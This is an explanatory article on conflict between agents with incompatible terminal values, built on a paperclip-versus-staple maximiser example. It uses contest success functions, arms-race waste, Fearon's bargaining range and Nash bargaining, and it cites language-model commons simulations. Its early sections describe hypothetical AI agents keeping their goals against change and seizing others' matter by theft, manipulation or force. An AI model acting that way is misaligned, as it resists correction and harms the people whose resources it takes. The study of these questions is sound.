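# Conflict between agents with incompatible terminal values over shared resources

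## What makes two goals incompatible

Two agents have incompatible terminal values when each wants something different for its own sake and the available resources cannot fully satisfy both. The agents may be people, states, firms or machines, and the resources may be land, energy or matter. Game theorists have studied these conflicts since the middle of the twentieth century, often with rival states in mind. Philosophers and artificial intelligence researchers began studying them later, because a machine could have goals unlike any human goal and pursue them without limit. Writers in all these fields want to know whether the agents would use up the resources by fighting over them, and which goal would prevail.

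The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary agent that always picks the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer*, a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong, gives it a goal that grows in proportion to the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts. A simpler version ignores duration and adds a second agent that wants staples. The two agents share 100 units of matter, and each unit can make one paperclip or one staple. Each agent cares only about the number of its own product, so neither dislikes the other's. To the staple maximiser, a unit made into a paperclip is no worse than a unit lost in any other way.

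Three numbers describe the outcome of any history of this small world: x paperclips, y staples, and w wasted units, which the agents either used up in fighting or never used. The three add up to 100.

### Goals, utility and efficiency

The first agent, the paperclip maximiser, has paperclips as a terminal value, which means it wants them for their own sake. Matter is an instrumental value for it, wanted only as a means of making paperclips. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls terminal values "final goals" and argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A philosopher who thinks that full rationality would lead every agent to the moral truth can still accept this thesis, because an agent can be skilled at planning without being fully rational in that sense.

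If the thesis is right, the staple maximiser cannot persuade the paperclip maximiser to want staples. The paperclip maximiser may know everything about staples and still have no reason to want one. It also has a reason to keep its goal because, as Yudkowsky notes, it would expect fewer paperclips to exist if it stopped wanting them. New information can change what it wants as a means to paperclips. If it learns that some unit of matter is useless for making them, it drops its claim to that unit, but its terminal value does not change.

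A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The paperclip maximiser's utility is x and the staple maximiser's is y. Both are linear, so each further unit adds as much utility as the last, without limit. When an agent is unsure what will happen, its expected utility is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a fight would destroy 20 units and give the paperclip maximiser an even chance of taking the other 80. The fight is worth 0.5 × 80 = 40 paperclips to it, so it would accept a certain 41 instead of fighting but turn down a certain 39. People rarely treat money like this. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) point out in the textbook *Multiagent Systems* that most people would take nearly a million dollars for sure over an even chance of two million.

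The case for modelling agents in this way rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. If an agent's preferences over outcomes and gambles meet a short list of consistency conditions, its choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. One of the conditions rules out circular preferences. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so keeps driving between them without ending up better off. Other agents can also exploit such preferences. Bostrom is less sure that this pushes every agent towards consistency, because an agent that never expects to meet a clever exploiter loses little by holding a few incoherent beliefs. The argument is strongest for agents like the paperclip maximiser, which has a clever competitor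 for everything it owns.

A utility number compares outcomes for one agent only. Multiplying all of the staple maximiser's utilities by 1,000 wouldn't change its choices, so adding the two agents' utilities can't show which outcome is better overall. Game theorists therefore use a weaker standard. One outcome Pareto-dominates another if at least one agent prefers it and no agent prefers the other, and an outcome is Pareto efficient if no available alternative dominates it. In the example, if w is above zero, the outcome is inefficient because one agent could have had one more paperclip or staple without the other losing any. If w is zero, the outcome is efficient, whether the split is 50 of each, 99 of one and 1 of the other, or 100 paperclips and no staples.

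### Why unrelated goals call for the same resources

The example assumes that both agents need the same matter. The best-known argument that this holds for agents in general is in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). It argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that persist unless somebody deliberately counteracts them. One is the drive to acquire resources, since more space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as the ways a system might get what others hold. Its main example is a robot that wants only to win chess games but still has reason to rob banks, because money buys chess books and tutors.

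Bostrom restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. People with quite different aims all have reason to fill in a tax return, for example, but none of them has an urge to do it. Acquiring matter and energy is the clearest case of such an intermediate goal, because a mature technology could turn them into almost anything. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the matter of distant stars to build defences around the planet and computers that work out better plans for it.

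Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model the argument mathematically. They divide the universe into regions, and let an agent act in each region with the resources it assigns there. The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities over all the regions, so it is indifferent to a region whose state doesn't affect that sum. Suppose that some course of action in such a region needs only resources the agent isn't using elsewhere, and returns them all along with new ones, as solar panels can generate more energy than it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a "cheap lunch", and they prove that the agent can add one to its plan without losing any utility. If the new resources then allow something better in a region it does care about, it gains utility. A paperclip maximiser that is indifferent to staples may therefore still take the staple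 maximiser's matter.

The model is partly a reply to critics who expect capable agents to be peaceful, such as the AI researcher Mark Waser, who had argued that cooperation and trade are also convergent goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares partly agree. Their agent trades, but only while trade brings in more than taking the resources by force. How often that holds depends on how much the agent loses by using force, and the model is little help here because only one agent in it makes choices and nobody fights back. Bostrom likewise warned that powerful rivals complicate the analysis in ways researchers did not yet fully understand, and that an agent among equals may lose more by expanding than it gains. Convergence therefore explains why the two maximisers want the same 100 units, but not what they do once each has noticed the other.

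The same theory also gives a reason for restraint. Omohundro counts efficiency among the drives. A system will try to make every joule and every atom count towards its goal, and will shift resources between uses until the last unit in each contributes equally to the goal. Matter that the paperclip maximiser uses for weapons cannot become paperclips, so building weapons is worthwhile only while each unit of matter put into them wins or saves at least one unit.

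### Competing goals and opposed goals

Agents with different goals do not necessarily conflict. Suppose two agents share 100 units of material, and each paperclip or staple takes one unit. If one agent wants only 20 paperclips and the other wants only 30 staples, half the material is left over. In *Of Justice*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume imagined a world where everyone has more than the greediest person could want, and concluded that nobody there would think of dividing goods into mine and yours. People already treat air this way. Hume thought that a country with plenty of land but hardly any water might treat only the water as property.

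Whether a resource is plentiful, however, depends on how much the agents want, and a linear value has no upper limit. A trillion units would leave the two maximisers as much at odds as 100 do. Bounded values, which a limited amount can almost fully satisfy, leave more room for both agents to get what they want, though perhaps less than one would think. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still use more resources to recount them repeatedly, becoming very slightly more confident of success each time. If using the extra resources has no downside for the agent, it has no reason to stop.

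The two maximisers have different goals and too little matter for both. If no matter is wasted, each extra paperclip means one fewer staple, so dividing the matter is a pure conflict, which game theorists call a constant-sum game. But suppose there are 100 units, and a fight would destroy 40 and leave each side with 30. Both agents would do better under any division of the full 100 that gives the paperclip maximiser more than 30 units and less than 70, such as 45 for it and 55 for the staple maximiser. That range is 40 units wide, the amount the fight would destroy. The agents disagree about where in the range to settle, but both prefer anywhere in it to fighting.

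The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of international conflict on this mixture in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He treated pure conflict, in which the two sides' interests are completely opposed, as a special case that would arise in a war of extermination and hardly anywhere else. For Schelling, winning means gaining by one's own values, not relative to the adversary, and a side can do that by bargaining or by avoiding damage that both sides would suffer. The staple maximiser fits this description better than most states do, because it values 55 staples the same whether its rival has 45 paperclips or none. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "conflict" only for outcomes of such mixed situations that are not Pareto efficient. A fight that leaves each side with 30 is also a costly conflict, meaning that every agent involved would have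 preferred some other available outcome.

If the second agent is instead a paperclip minimiser, its utility is −x, and the two utilities sum to zero in every outcome. This holds even when matter that could have become paperclips is destroyed, because the minimiser gains what the first agent loses. Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that every outcome of such a game is Pareto efficient. The agents therefore have no shared interest in saving resources. Hammond and colleagues exclude these cases from their account of failed cooperation because neither agent can gain without an equal loss to the other.

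An agent can also be partly hostile. One that wants staples but counts each paperclip as a loss of k staples has utility y − kx from x paperclips and y staples. If the alternative is again a fight that burns 40 units and leaves 30 of each product, this agent prefers a full division only if it yields fewer than 30 + 40/(1 + k) paperclips. The paperclip maximiser still requires more than 30. When the staple agent is merely indifferent to paperclips (k = 0), the limit is 70, which leaves a wide range of divisions that both agents prefer to fighting. The limit falls to 50 at k = 1 and to 40 at k = 3, and the range shrinks towards nothing as k grows.

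Two agents that want the same thing can still conflict if each wants it for itself. If both want as many paperclips as possible to exist, regardless of who owns them, either can give the other all 100 units without regret, and they do badly only if they coordinate badly. Hume made a similar point about people, arguing that if everyone cared as much about others as about themselves, nobody would mark the boundaries between fields. But if each agent wants the paperclips in its own warehouse, they conflict in the same way as an agent that wants paperclips and one that wants staples. Hammond and colleagues likewise distinguish teammates who win a prize together or not at all, whose preferences are identical, from two contestants for a single prize, whose preferences are only symmetric. Two firms that each want profit for themselves are like the contestants.

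### How much is wasted, and which goal is realised

The outcome still depends on how many of the 100 units the agents waste and how the rest is divided between paperclips and staples. Wasting less can leave one agent worse off. If the staple maximiser surrenders at once, the agents waste nothing, and the world holds 100 paperclips and no staples. If it fights to a truce that leaves 30 of each, the agents waste 40 units, but the staple maximiser is better off than if it had surrendered.

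A game theorist takes the goals as given and works out what each agent would do if it reasoned well about the other. A value theorist examines the goals themselves and asks, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith does, whether some values will inevitably lose influence to others that prize growth and power for their own sake. A welfarist, who judges an outcome only by how well individuals fare in it, asks whether the paperclips or the staples make anyone better off, and if they don't, gives no weight to either.

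## How much a contest wastes

A contest is a situation in which agents spend resources to raise their share, or their chance, of a prize. Wars, lawsuits, election campaigns and lobbying are all contests. To work out how much the agents spend, economists need a contest success function, a rule that turns each side's effort into its share of the prize. Most use one that Gordon Tullock published in 1980 in his work on rent-seeking, the effort people put into winning favours such as a monopoly. In its simplest form, an agent's share of the prize equals its share of the total effort. If the paperclip maximiser spends 30 units of matter on weapons and the staple maximiser spends 10, the paperclip maximiser gets three quarters of the prize.

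Hirshleifer points out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) that the share can be either the proportion of the prize an agent receives or its probability of taking the whole prize. In the example, 60 units remain after arming, and a linear agent values a certain 45 of them exactly as much as a 75% chance of all 60. But a division leaves 45 paperclips and 15 staples, while a fight to the finish leaves 60 of one product and none of the other.

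### Why two equal agents lose half

In Tullock's contest, the prize is fixed and the contestants' effort doesn't reduce it, but the two maximisers use up part of the prize with every weapon they build. In *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) trace models in which agents divide their resources between producing and grabbing to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1954. In the version they present, each agent turns part of its resources into weapons and uses the rest to produce, and the agents then fight over their combined output.

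Let R be the total amount of matter, g the effort of one agent and G the effort of both together. The agent gets the fraction g/G of the R − G units that remain, which multiplies out to

(g/G) × (R − G) = R × g/G − g.

More effort raises the first term on the right, but each unit of effort also costs one unit. The agent therefore arms until its last unit of effort brings in one unit of matter. If the rival's effort stays the same, an extra unit of effort brings in R × (G − g)/G². For two equal agents, g is half of G, so the gain is R/(2G), which equals one when G = R/2. Each agent therefore spends R/4. With 100 units of matter, each agent turns 25 into weapons, 50 survive, and each ends up with 25 instead of the 50 it would have had if neither had armed.

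This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can do better by changing its own effort alone. Against a rival that spends 25, an agent that spends 20 gets 24.4 units, and one that spends 30 gets 24.5. Both agents would gain from restraint, since each would get 45 if each spent only 5. But either could then raise its effort to 17 and get about 60. Complete disarmament is even less stable, because an agent that spent a single unit on weapons would win all of the remaining 99 units from an unarmed rival.

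The agents can waste this much without fighting. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also consider agents that arm first and then negotiate, expecting to divide the pot according to each side's chance of winning. These agents arm exactly as much as agents that expect a war, since one more weapon raises the negotiated share by as much as it would raise the chance of victory. A war would add battle damage to the waste from arming. If it destroyed two fifths of the pot, each agent could expect 15 units instead of 25. The prospect of damage wouldn't make them arm less, because it reduces what an agent gains from another weapon and what it gives up to make one in the same proportion. Other rules for dividing the pot can lead to less arming.

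### More agents and more decisive fights

Tullock's general formula raises each agent's effort, g, to a power m, so the first of two agents wins with probability g₁^m/(g₁^m + g₂^m). Economists call m the decisiveness of the contest. An agent that puts in twice as much effort as its rival has odds of 2 to 1 when m = 1, 4 to 1 when m = 2, and about 1.4 to 1 when m = 0.5. When m is low, luck matters a great deal. As m grows without limit, the agent that puts in more effort becomes certain to win. Hirshleifer identifies this limit with the combat equations that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916.

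The general result takes one more step. Suppose an agent's current share is p. An extra unit of effort raises that share by m × p(1 − p)/g, and the agent gains this fraction of the surviving R − G units. The effort costs it only p units, because it would have lost the rest of that unit to its rivals anyway. For n equal agents, p is 1/n and g is G/n, and gain and cost balance when

G = m(n − 1) × (R − G).

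For every unit that is left, the agents spend m(n − 1) units on fighting. The fraction lost is therefore m(n − 1)/(1 + m(n − 1)).

| Number of equal agents | Lost at m = 0.5 | Lost at m = 1 | Lost at m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 5 | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 95% |

For two agents the formula reduces to m/(m + 1), the result that Garfinkel and Skaperdas derive. Hausken (2005), in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, studies any number of agents, each with its own resources, and finds that at m = 1 an agent's payoff is proportional to 1/n, as the formula also implies. The payoff falls faster with the number of agents if their combined resources are fixed at 100 units. Two agents then end up with 25 units each, five with 4 each, and ten with 1 each.

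The waste grows this fast partly because the pot is common, so each of ten agents loses only a tenth of the resources it puts into weapons. Contestants who fight over a fixed prize with their own resources lose everything they put in. For that case, *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives a total loss of m(n − 1)/n of the prize when m is at most 1. This matches the table at m = 1 but is smaller at lower values of m. Ten contestants at m = 0.5 would waste 45% of a fixed prize, compared with 82% of a common pot.

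Repeating a contest can increase the waste. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) analyses two contestants who fight repeatedly over which of them is the incumbent, with each round treating incumbent and challenger unequally. If the inequality is large enough, their total effort approaches the full value of the prize as the number of rounds grows, and each contestant's expected payoff falls to zero. An incumbent fights hard to avoid becoming the challenger, but over many rounds the incumbent almost certainly loses at least once. Two maximisers that could never permanently settle who owns a resource might be in a similar position.

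### The paradox of power

Suppose now that the paperclip maximiser starts with 70 units and the staple maximiser with 30, and that m = 1. The richer agent neither arms more nor wins more, because the condition for the best level of effort contains only the total amount of matter and the two efforts, not an agent's own holdings. Both agents still spend 25 units, which leaves the paperclip maximiser with 45 and the staple maximiser with 5. They split the combined 50 evenly.

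If each agent had used its own matter, the world would have held 70 paperclips and 30 staples. After the contest, each agent can expect 25 of its own product. On average, the paperclip maximiser loses 45 paperclips and the staple maximiser only 5 staples, so the contest changes the balance between their goals as well as the total output. Contests tend to narrow the gap between richer and poorer sides in this way, which Hirshleifer called the paradox of power. The poorer side gains more from grabbing than from producing, so it puts a larger share of its resources into weapons, here 25 of its 30 units compared with the richer side's 25 of 70.

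The agents get equal shares only if the poorer one has enough to match its rival's spending on weapons. In the model of Garfinkel and Skaperdas, that requires more than 25 of the 100 units at m = 1. An agent with less puts everything into weapons. With holdings of 90 and 10, for example, the staple maximiser spends all 10 of its units on weapons, and the paperclip maximiser's best reply is to spend about 22. About 68 units remain, and the paperclip maximiser gets 47 of them and the staple maximiser 22, more than double what it started with. In this model, any agent with less than a quarter of the matter gets more from the contest than it would keep if neither side fought. Such an agent has no reason to accept a peace based on existing holdings, although in this example both sides would still prefer a peaceful split of 70 and 30 to the contest.

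More decisive fights favour the richer side, but Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith conclude in *The Paradox of Power* that it improves its relative position only when decisiveness (m) is high enough. In the model, that point is about m = 4 for holdings of 70 and 30. At m = 2, the staple maximiser spends all 30 of its units, the paperclip maximiser spends about 33, and the paperclip maximiser gets 55% of what remains, well below the 70% it started with. At m = 4 it gets 71%, but it is still far worse off in absolute terms, with about 23 paperclips.

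The paradox also depends on linear values. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that if the agents dislike risk, or if each needs a mixture of different goods, the richer agent arms more heavily and is more likely to win. Two maximisers, one caring only about the expected number of paperclips and the other only about the expected number of staples, meet the conditions for the paradox better than most human rivals.

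Skill at production is a handicap in this model. Suppose the agents begin with 50 units of raw matter each, and the paperclip maximiser can refine each unit into four usable ones while the staple maximiser gets only one. The paperclip maximiser then gives up four usable units for every raw unit it turns into weapons, while its rival gives up one. It puts 21 raw units into weapons and its rival puts in 42, so it gets only a third of the pot, most of which it produced. Garfinkel and Skaperdas see the same pattern in history, where kings, lords and knights owed their standard of living to their power to coerce.

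### When the waste is smaller

In Tullock's formula, the outcome depends on the ratio between the two sides' efforts, so an agent that makes no effort loses everything to a rival that makes any. Hirshleifer considered this a serious flaw because it means that neither mutual peace nor one-sided surrender can be an equilibrium, though both happen in the world. He proposed making success depend on the difference between the two efforts, through an S-shaped curve on which even an unarmed side keeps something. He thought this suited conflicts where places of refuge, poor information and tired victors make it hard to collect all the spoils.

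In his first example, two sides contest a fixed prize of 100, with a sensitivity of 0.04. A side that spends 10 against an unarmed rival raises its share from 50% to about 60%, so it gains slightly less than it spends. Neither side therefore arms, and each gets 50 with nothing wasted. In another example, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more spends about 66, while the other spends nothing and keeps about 7% of the prize. Peace is harder to sustain when two agents share a common pot, because each bears only half the cost of its own weapons. With 100 units in the pot, the sensitivity would have to be 0.02 or less for neither to arm.

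An advantage in defence also matters, though how much depends on what the agents defend. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that the defender is usually, but not always, in the stronger position, and represent this by giving one side's weapons extra weight. In a fight over a common pot, the extra weight changes each side's share but not the total loss. If the paperclip maximiser's weapons count four times as much as the staple maximiser's, the paperclip maximiser spends about 17 units and the staple maximiser 33. The paperclip maximiser gets two thirds of the pot, which still contains only 50 units.

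The loss falls when each agent can guard its own holdings. Suppose each maximiser owns 50 units and builds its defences first, where the other can see them, and that one unit of defence offsets ten units of attack. An agent that puts 4.6 units into defence and keeps the other 45.4 is safe, because the first unit of an attack would capture slightly less than one unit, and each later unit would capture even less. Together, the two agents would put about 9 of their 100 units into defence. If one unit of defence offset only one unit of attack, each agent would need 25 units of defence to be safe, and half the matter would go into defences. Effective defence can remove most of the waste, but only for property that an agent already holds and can protect.

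In the standard model, both agents also permanently lose the effort they spend. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulates 10,000 agents on a grid, each of which can cooperate with its neighbours, exploit them or fight them. Fights follow Tullock's formula, but the winner takes the loser's stake, so fighting moves wealth without destroying it. The waste comes from forgone cooperation, which is the only source of wealth in the simulation. Every agent loses a tenth of its holdings each round, so a population without cooperators eventually has nothing left to fight over. The maximisers' losses would shrink in the same way if they could melt captured weapons down into paperclips.

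Real conflicts usually waste much less than half of what is at stake. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, put world military spending in 2023 at more than two trillion dollars, or about 2.3% of world output. They also cite an estimate that countries lost an average of 8% of their consumption to conflict over thirty years, with losses close to half in many poor countries. They attribute much of the variation to law, capable governments and social norms, all of which make property more secure. These figures don't test the formula, since they include destruction and lost investment and leave out most of the property that nobody was contesting. In 2007 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest success functions. The 50% figure is best taken as the waste under one kind of lawlessness, in which everything is open to seizure and no agent can commit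 to disarming.

### Overusing a common stock

Agents can also waste resources without making weapons. If they harvest a stock that regrows, such as fish or timber, they may take so much that little is left to regrow, which reduces the amount available later.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that tests whether language models avoid this. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, they talk, and the remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses. Together, the agents can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, because the other 50 tons grow back to 100, so they can catch 600 tons in a year. If each agent takes 20 tons in the first month, they empty the lake and get 100 tons in total.

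The incentive to overfish resembles the incentive to arm. An agent that catches one extra ton now keeps all of it. Next month there are two tons less fish, but if the five agents share the shortfall equally, that agent loses only 0.4 tons. With two agents, it would lose a full ton and gain nothing overall. In both the lake and the contest, an agent keeps what it takes and shares the resulting loss with the others, so more agents mean more waste. The remedies differ because no agent on the lake can win by destroying the others' means of fishing, and each gains from the others' restraint even if it never trusts them with anything else. Races to settle unclaimed space may waste resources in a similar way.

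Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested emptied the stock before the year ended. Even the best kept it going in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication helped a great deal, as did prompting the agents to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. Many of the weaker models seemed unable to work out how their own catch would later affect the group, which is a failure of reasoning more than a sign of greed. The models date from 2024, so their survival rates are weak evidence about later systems.

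*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), another simulation from the same year, includes open violence. Language-model agents live in a world with food and land, and each day every agent chooses whether to farm, trade or fight others for their resources. All of them are motivated primarily by survival.

Neither experiment pits agents with different terminal values against each other. The researchers' prompts give the agents their goals, which are mostly the same kind of self-interest. Each agent wants fish, or food and land, for itself. When they ruin the lake, they fail to coordinate on something they all want. Overfishing would deplete the lake in the same way whatever the agents wanted the fish for, so the results bear on how agents with different terminal values might waste a shared resource. But they are not evidence of how systems with different terminal values of their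 own would treat each other. To study that, researchers would need agents that want different things for their own sake and keep wanting them when the prompt changes.

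## How a settlement divides the resources

If a fight would waste matter, two agents that both want matter should be able to find a split that each prefers to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon made this the starting point for a theory of war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He argued that even when each side expects to gain more from a war than it would lose, both could do better by agreeing beforehand on something close to the war's likely result, because they would avoid the losses of fighting. A theory of war therefore has to explain what stopped them from agreeing, whereas many scholars had thought it enough to show that each side expected a net gain.

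Fearon's model treats war as a lottery in which the winner takes everything in dispute and both sides use up resources by fighting. Suppose the paperclip and staple maximisers dispute 100 units of matter, the paperclip maximiser would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would use up 10 units of each side's other matter. The paperclip maximiser then expects a net gain of 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 units from war, and the staple maximiser expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. The paperclip maximiser prefers any split that gives it more than 50 units, and the staple maximiser prefers any split that gives it more than 30, which leaves less than 70 for its rival. Both therefore prefer a split to war if it gives the paperclip maximiser between 50 and 70 units, an interval Fearon calls the bargaining range.

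As shares of the whole, the range runs from p − a to p + b, where p is the paperclip maximiser's chance of winning, a is its cost of war and b is the staple maximiser's. The range is a + b wide, whatever the balance of power. If p rose to 0.8, the range would shift to 70–90 units but stay 20 units wide. Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of the prize, so two states with little to gain from beating each other have high costs in this sense, even if neither expects much damage.

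In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses a version in which war destroys some of the contested resources. If war destroys 20 of the 100 units, the paperclip maximiser expects 0.6 × 80 = 48 from fighting and the staple maximiser expects 0.4 × 80 = 32, so the paperclip maximiser's share in a settlement can range from 48 to 68. This range is as wide as before, but the stronger side now bears more of the loss from war because it was more likely to win the matter that war destroys. In both versions, a settlement avoids the losses from fighting but doesn't recover what the agents have already used to arm themselves.

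Fearon's result requires that the disputed resource be divisible, that neither side enjoy risk, and that there be a true probability of victory, even if the agents disagree about what it is. Under these conditions, there is always a range of settlements that would leave both sides better off in expectation than fighting, though such disagreement or distrust can prevent the agents from reaching one.

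### Attitudes to risk

Two linear maximisers care only about the expected number of paperclips or staples, but other agents may prefer a safe share to a gamble, or the reverse. *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a set of university lecture notes, works out Fearon's range for agents whose utility is a power of their share. With a power of 0.5, utility is concave: each further unit of matter adds less than the last, and a quarter of the matter gives the agent half its maximum utility. With a power of 2, utility is convex: each further unit adds more than the last, and half the matter gives the agent only a quarter of its maximum.

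Suppose again that the paperclip maximiser would win with probability 0.6, and that war reduces each side's utility by a tenth of the utility of holding everything. If holding everything has a utility of 1, the expected utility of war is 0.5 for the paperclip maximiser and 0.3 for its rival. The table shows how many units each agent needs in peace to do as well as it would expect to in war, if both have utility functions of the same shape.

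| Power | Paperclip maximiser needs | Staple maximiser needs | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (concave) | 25 | 9 | 25 to 91 |
| 1 (linear) | 50 | 30 | 50 to 70 |
| 1.2 (slightly convex) | 56 | 37 | 56 to 63 |
| 2 (convex) | 71 | 55 | none |

Concave values widen the range because war brings risk as well as losses from fighting, and these agents will accept less than they would win on average to avoid the risk. As Fearon points out, they would have a range even if fighting caused no losses. With a power of 0.5 and no losses from fighting, it would run from 36 to 84.

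Convex values narrow the range of settlements that both agents prefer to war, and can eliminate it. An agent might have such values if it wanted a single enormous paperclip that took nearly all the matter to build, since half the matter would be of little use to it. If utility rises with the square of an agent's share, the two agents together need 126 units to do as well as they expect to from war, but there are only 100 to divide. When war is more damaging, the range survives a greater appetite for risk. In the lecture notes, war reduces each side's utility by a fifth of the maximum instead of a tenth, and the range still exists at the power 1.5, though not at 2. Fearon doubts that many leaders have had such risk-seeking preferences. He compares a leader who did to a compulsive gambler, and suggests Hitler as a possible exception.

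Even these agents can do better than fight by drawing lots for all 100 units, with a 60% chance for the paperclip maximiser. The draw is worth 0.6 to the paperclip maximiser and 0.4 to its rival, each 0.1 more than war, because it offers the same gamble without the damage. Any draw that gives the paperclip maximiser a chance between 50% and 70% would be better for both than war, whatever the shape of their values.

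Lotteries also help with prizes that can't be divided. Fearon mentions Mafia bosses who apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. Taking turns is another option. The dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War could in principle have ended with the two candidates reigning in alternate years, but Fearon thinks this would have broken too many conventions to work. Unlike a split, a lottery for everything leaves the loser with nothing. A war would still be worth 0.3 or 0.5 to the loser, so it will fight unless something makes it keep the agreement.

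### Where in the range the agents settle

The two linear maximisers still have to choose a point between 50 and 70. Under the best-known rule, from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), they choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement.

Here the disagreement point is war, worth 50 and 30. If the paperclip maximiser gets x units, the product is

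(x − 50) × (70 − x).

If the paperclip maximiser receives 55 units, the product of the two agents' gains over war is 5 × 15 = 75. At 60 units the product is 10 × 10 = 100, and at 65 it is 75 again. Nash's solution maximises this product, so it gives 60 units to the paperclip maximiser and 40 to the staple maximiser. Each agent's share equals its chance of winning a war, and neither bears the losses of fighting one.

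The split depends on how much war would harm each agent, as well as on its chance of winning. Suppose war would do 5 units of harm to the paperclip maximiser and 25 to the staple maximiser. War is then worth 55 units to the paperclip maximiser and 15 to the staple maximiser, so both prefer a settlement that gives the paperclip maximiser between 55 and 85 units. The product of their gains over war is largest at 70. The staple maximiser gets 30 units instead of 40, although it is as likely to win as before. With linear values, the paperclip maximiser's share is its chance of winning plus half the difference between the staple maximiser's harm and its own. If the harms were swapped, it would get only 50 units despite being more likely to win. Each agent therefore gains from anything that makes disagreement worse for the other, which gives it a motive to make threats.

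An agent that dislikes risk also gets a smaller share. Suppose again that war would lose each agent a tenth of the value it places on having all the units, but that only the staple maximiser has a concave value function, with the power 0.5. It would accept as few as 9 units to avoid a war, and Nash's solution gives it 27 units instead of 40. Its first few units matter most to it, so it concedes a lot to be sure of them.

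Nash set out four conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and proved that only maximizing the product of the agents' gains meets them all. The agents should not pass up an outcome that both would prefer. If their positions are identical, they should gain equally. Measuring either agent's utility in different units should not change the outcome. Removing options that the agents would not have chosen should not change what they choose. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that the same solution follows if the first condition, efficiency, is replaced with one based on what each agent can get without a deal.

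The condition about removing options has drawn the most criticism. According to *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025), objections of this kind led economists to propose other solutions, such as one that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published in 1975. Their solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have gained. For the two linear maximisers, it also gives 60 and 40. Suppose a physical limit prevents the paperclip maximiser from using more than 65 units. Nash's solution stays at 60 and 40, because the limit removes only splits it would not have chosen. The paperclip maximiser can now gain at most 15 units and its rival 20, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky split moves to about 58.6 and 41.4. It is hard to settle by argument whether a lost possibility should weaken an agent's claim, but the two rules differ little in this example.

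Real negotiators may also differ in patience, speed or ability to commit. Economists allow for this by giving one side's gain more weight in the product. If the paperclip maximiser has nine tenths of the weight, it gets 68 units. As its weight approaches one, its share approaches 70, and the staple maximiser's share falls towards the 30 it could expect from war.

### Comparing the two agents' gains

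Nash's rule selects the split with the highest product of the two agents' gains, so applying it doesn't require comparing the value of a paperclip with that of a staple. Rescaling one agent's utilities multiplies every product by the same amount, so the same split still has the highest product. A rule that gave both agents equal gains would need a common scale for their utilities, which their choices don't provide. Economists often avoid this problem by assuming that both parties value money in the same way, but the two maximisers would use money only to buy matter.

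Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, propose a scale that does not require money. An outcome's score for an agent is the fraction of all possible outcomes that the agent likes no more than that one. When 100 units are divided between a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser, a split with 60 paperclips scores 0.6 for the paperclip maximiser and 0.4 for the staple maximiser. The compromise is the outcome that maximises the lower of the two scores, which here is 50 of each. The scores depend only on how each agent ranks the outcomes, so disliking risk does not put an agent at a disadvantage.

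They also describe a procedure, the "multimatum", that leads to this compromise even if the person who enforces it knows nothing about what the agents want. One agent offers a set of outcomes. The other either picks one or offers its own set, which must be at least as large and from which the first agent must choose.

Suppose the paperclip maximiser offers only the splits that give it at least 60 units. These are 40% of all splits, so the staple maximiser can reply with the 40% it likes best, which give the paperclip maximiser between 0 and 40 units. The paperclip maximiser then takes 40. It does better by offering every split that gives it at least 50, because the staple maximiser can then do no better than accept the even split. Echenique and Núñez prove that, under fairly mild conditions, agents who think ahead always end at a compromise.

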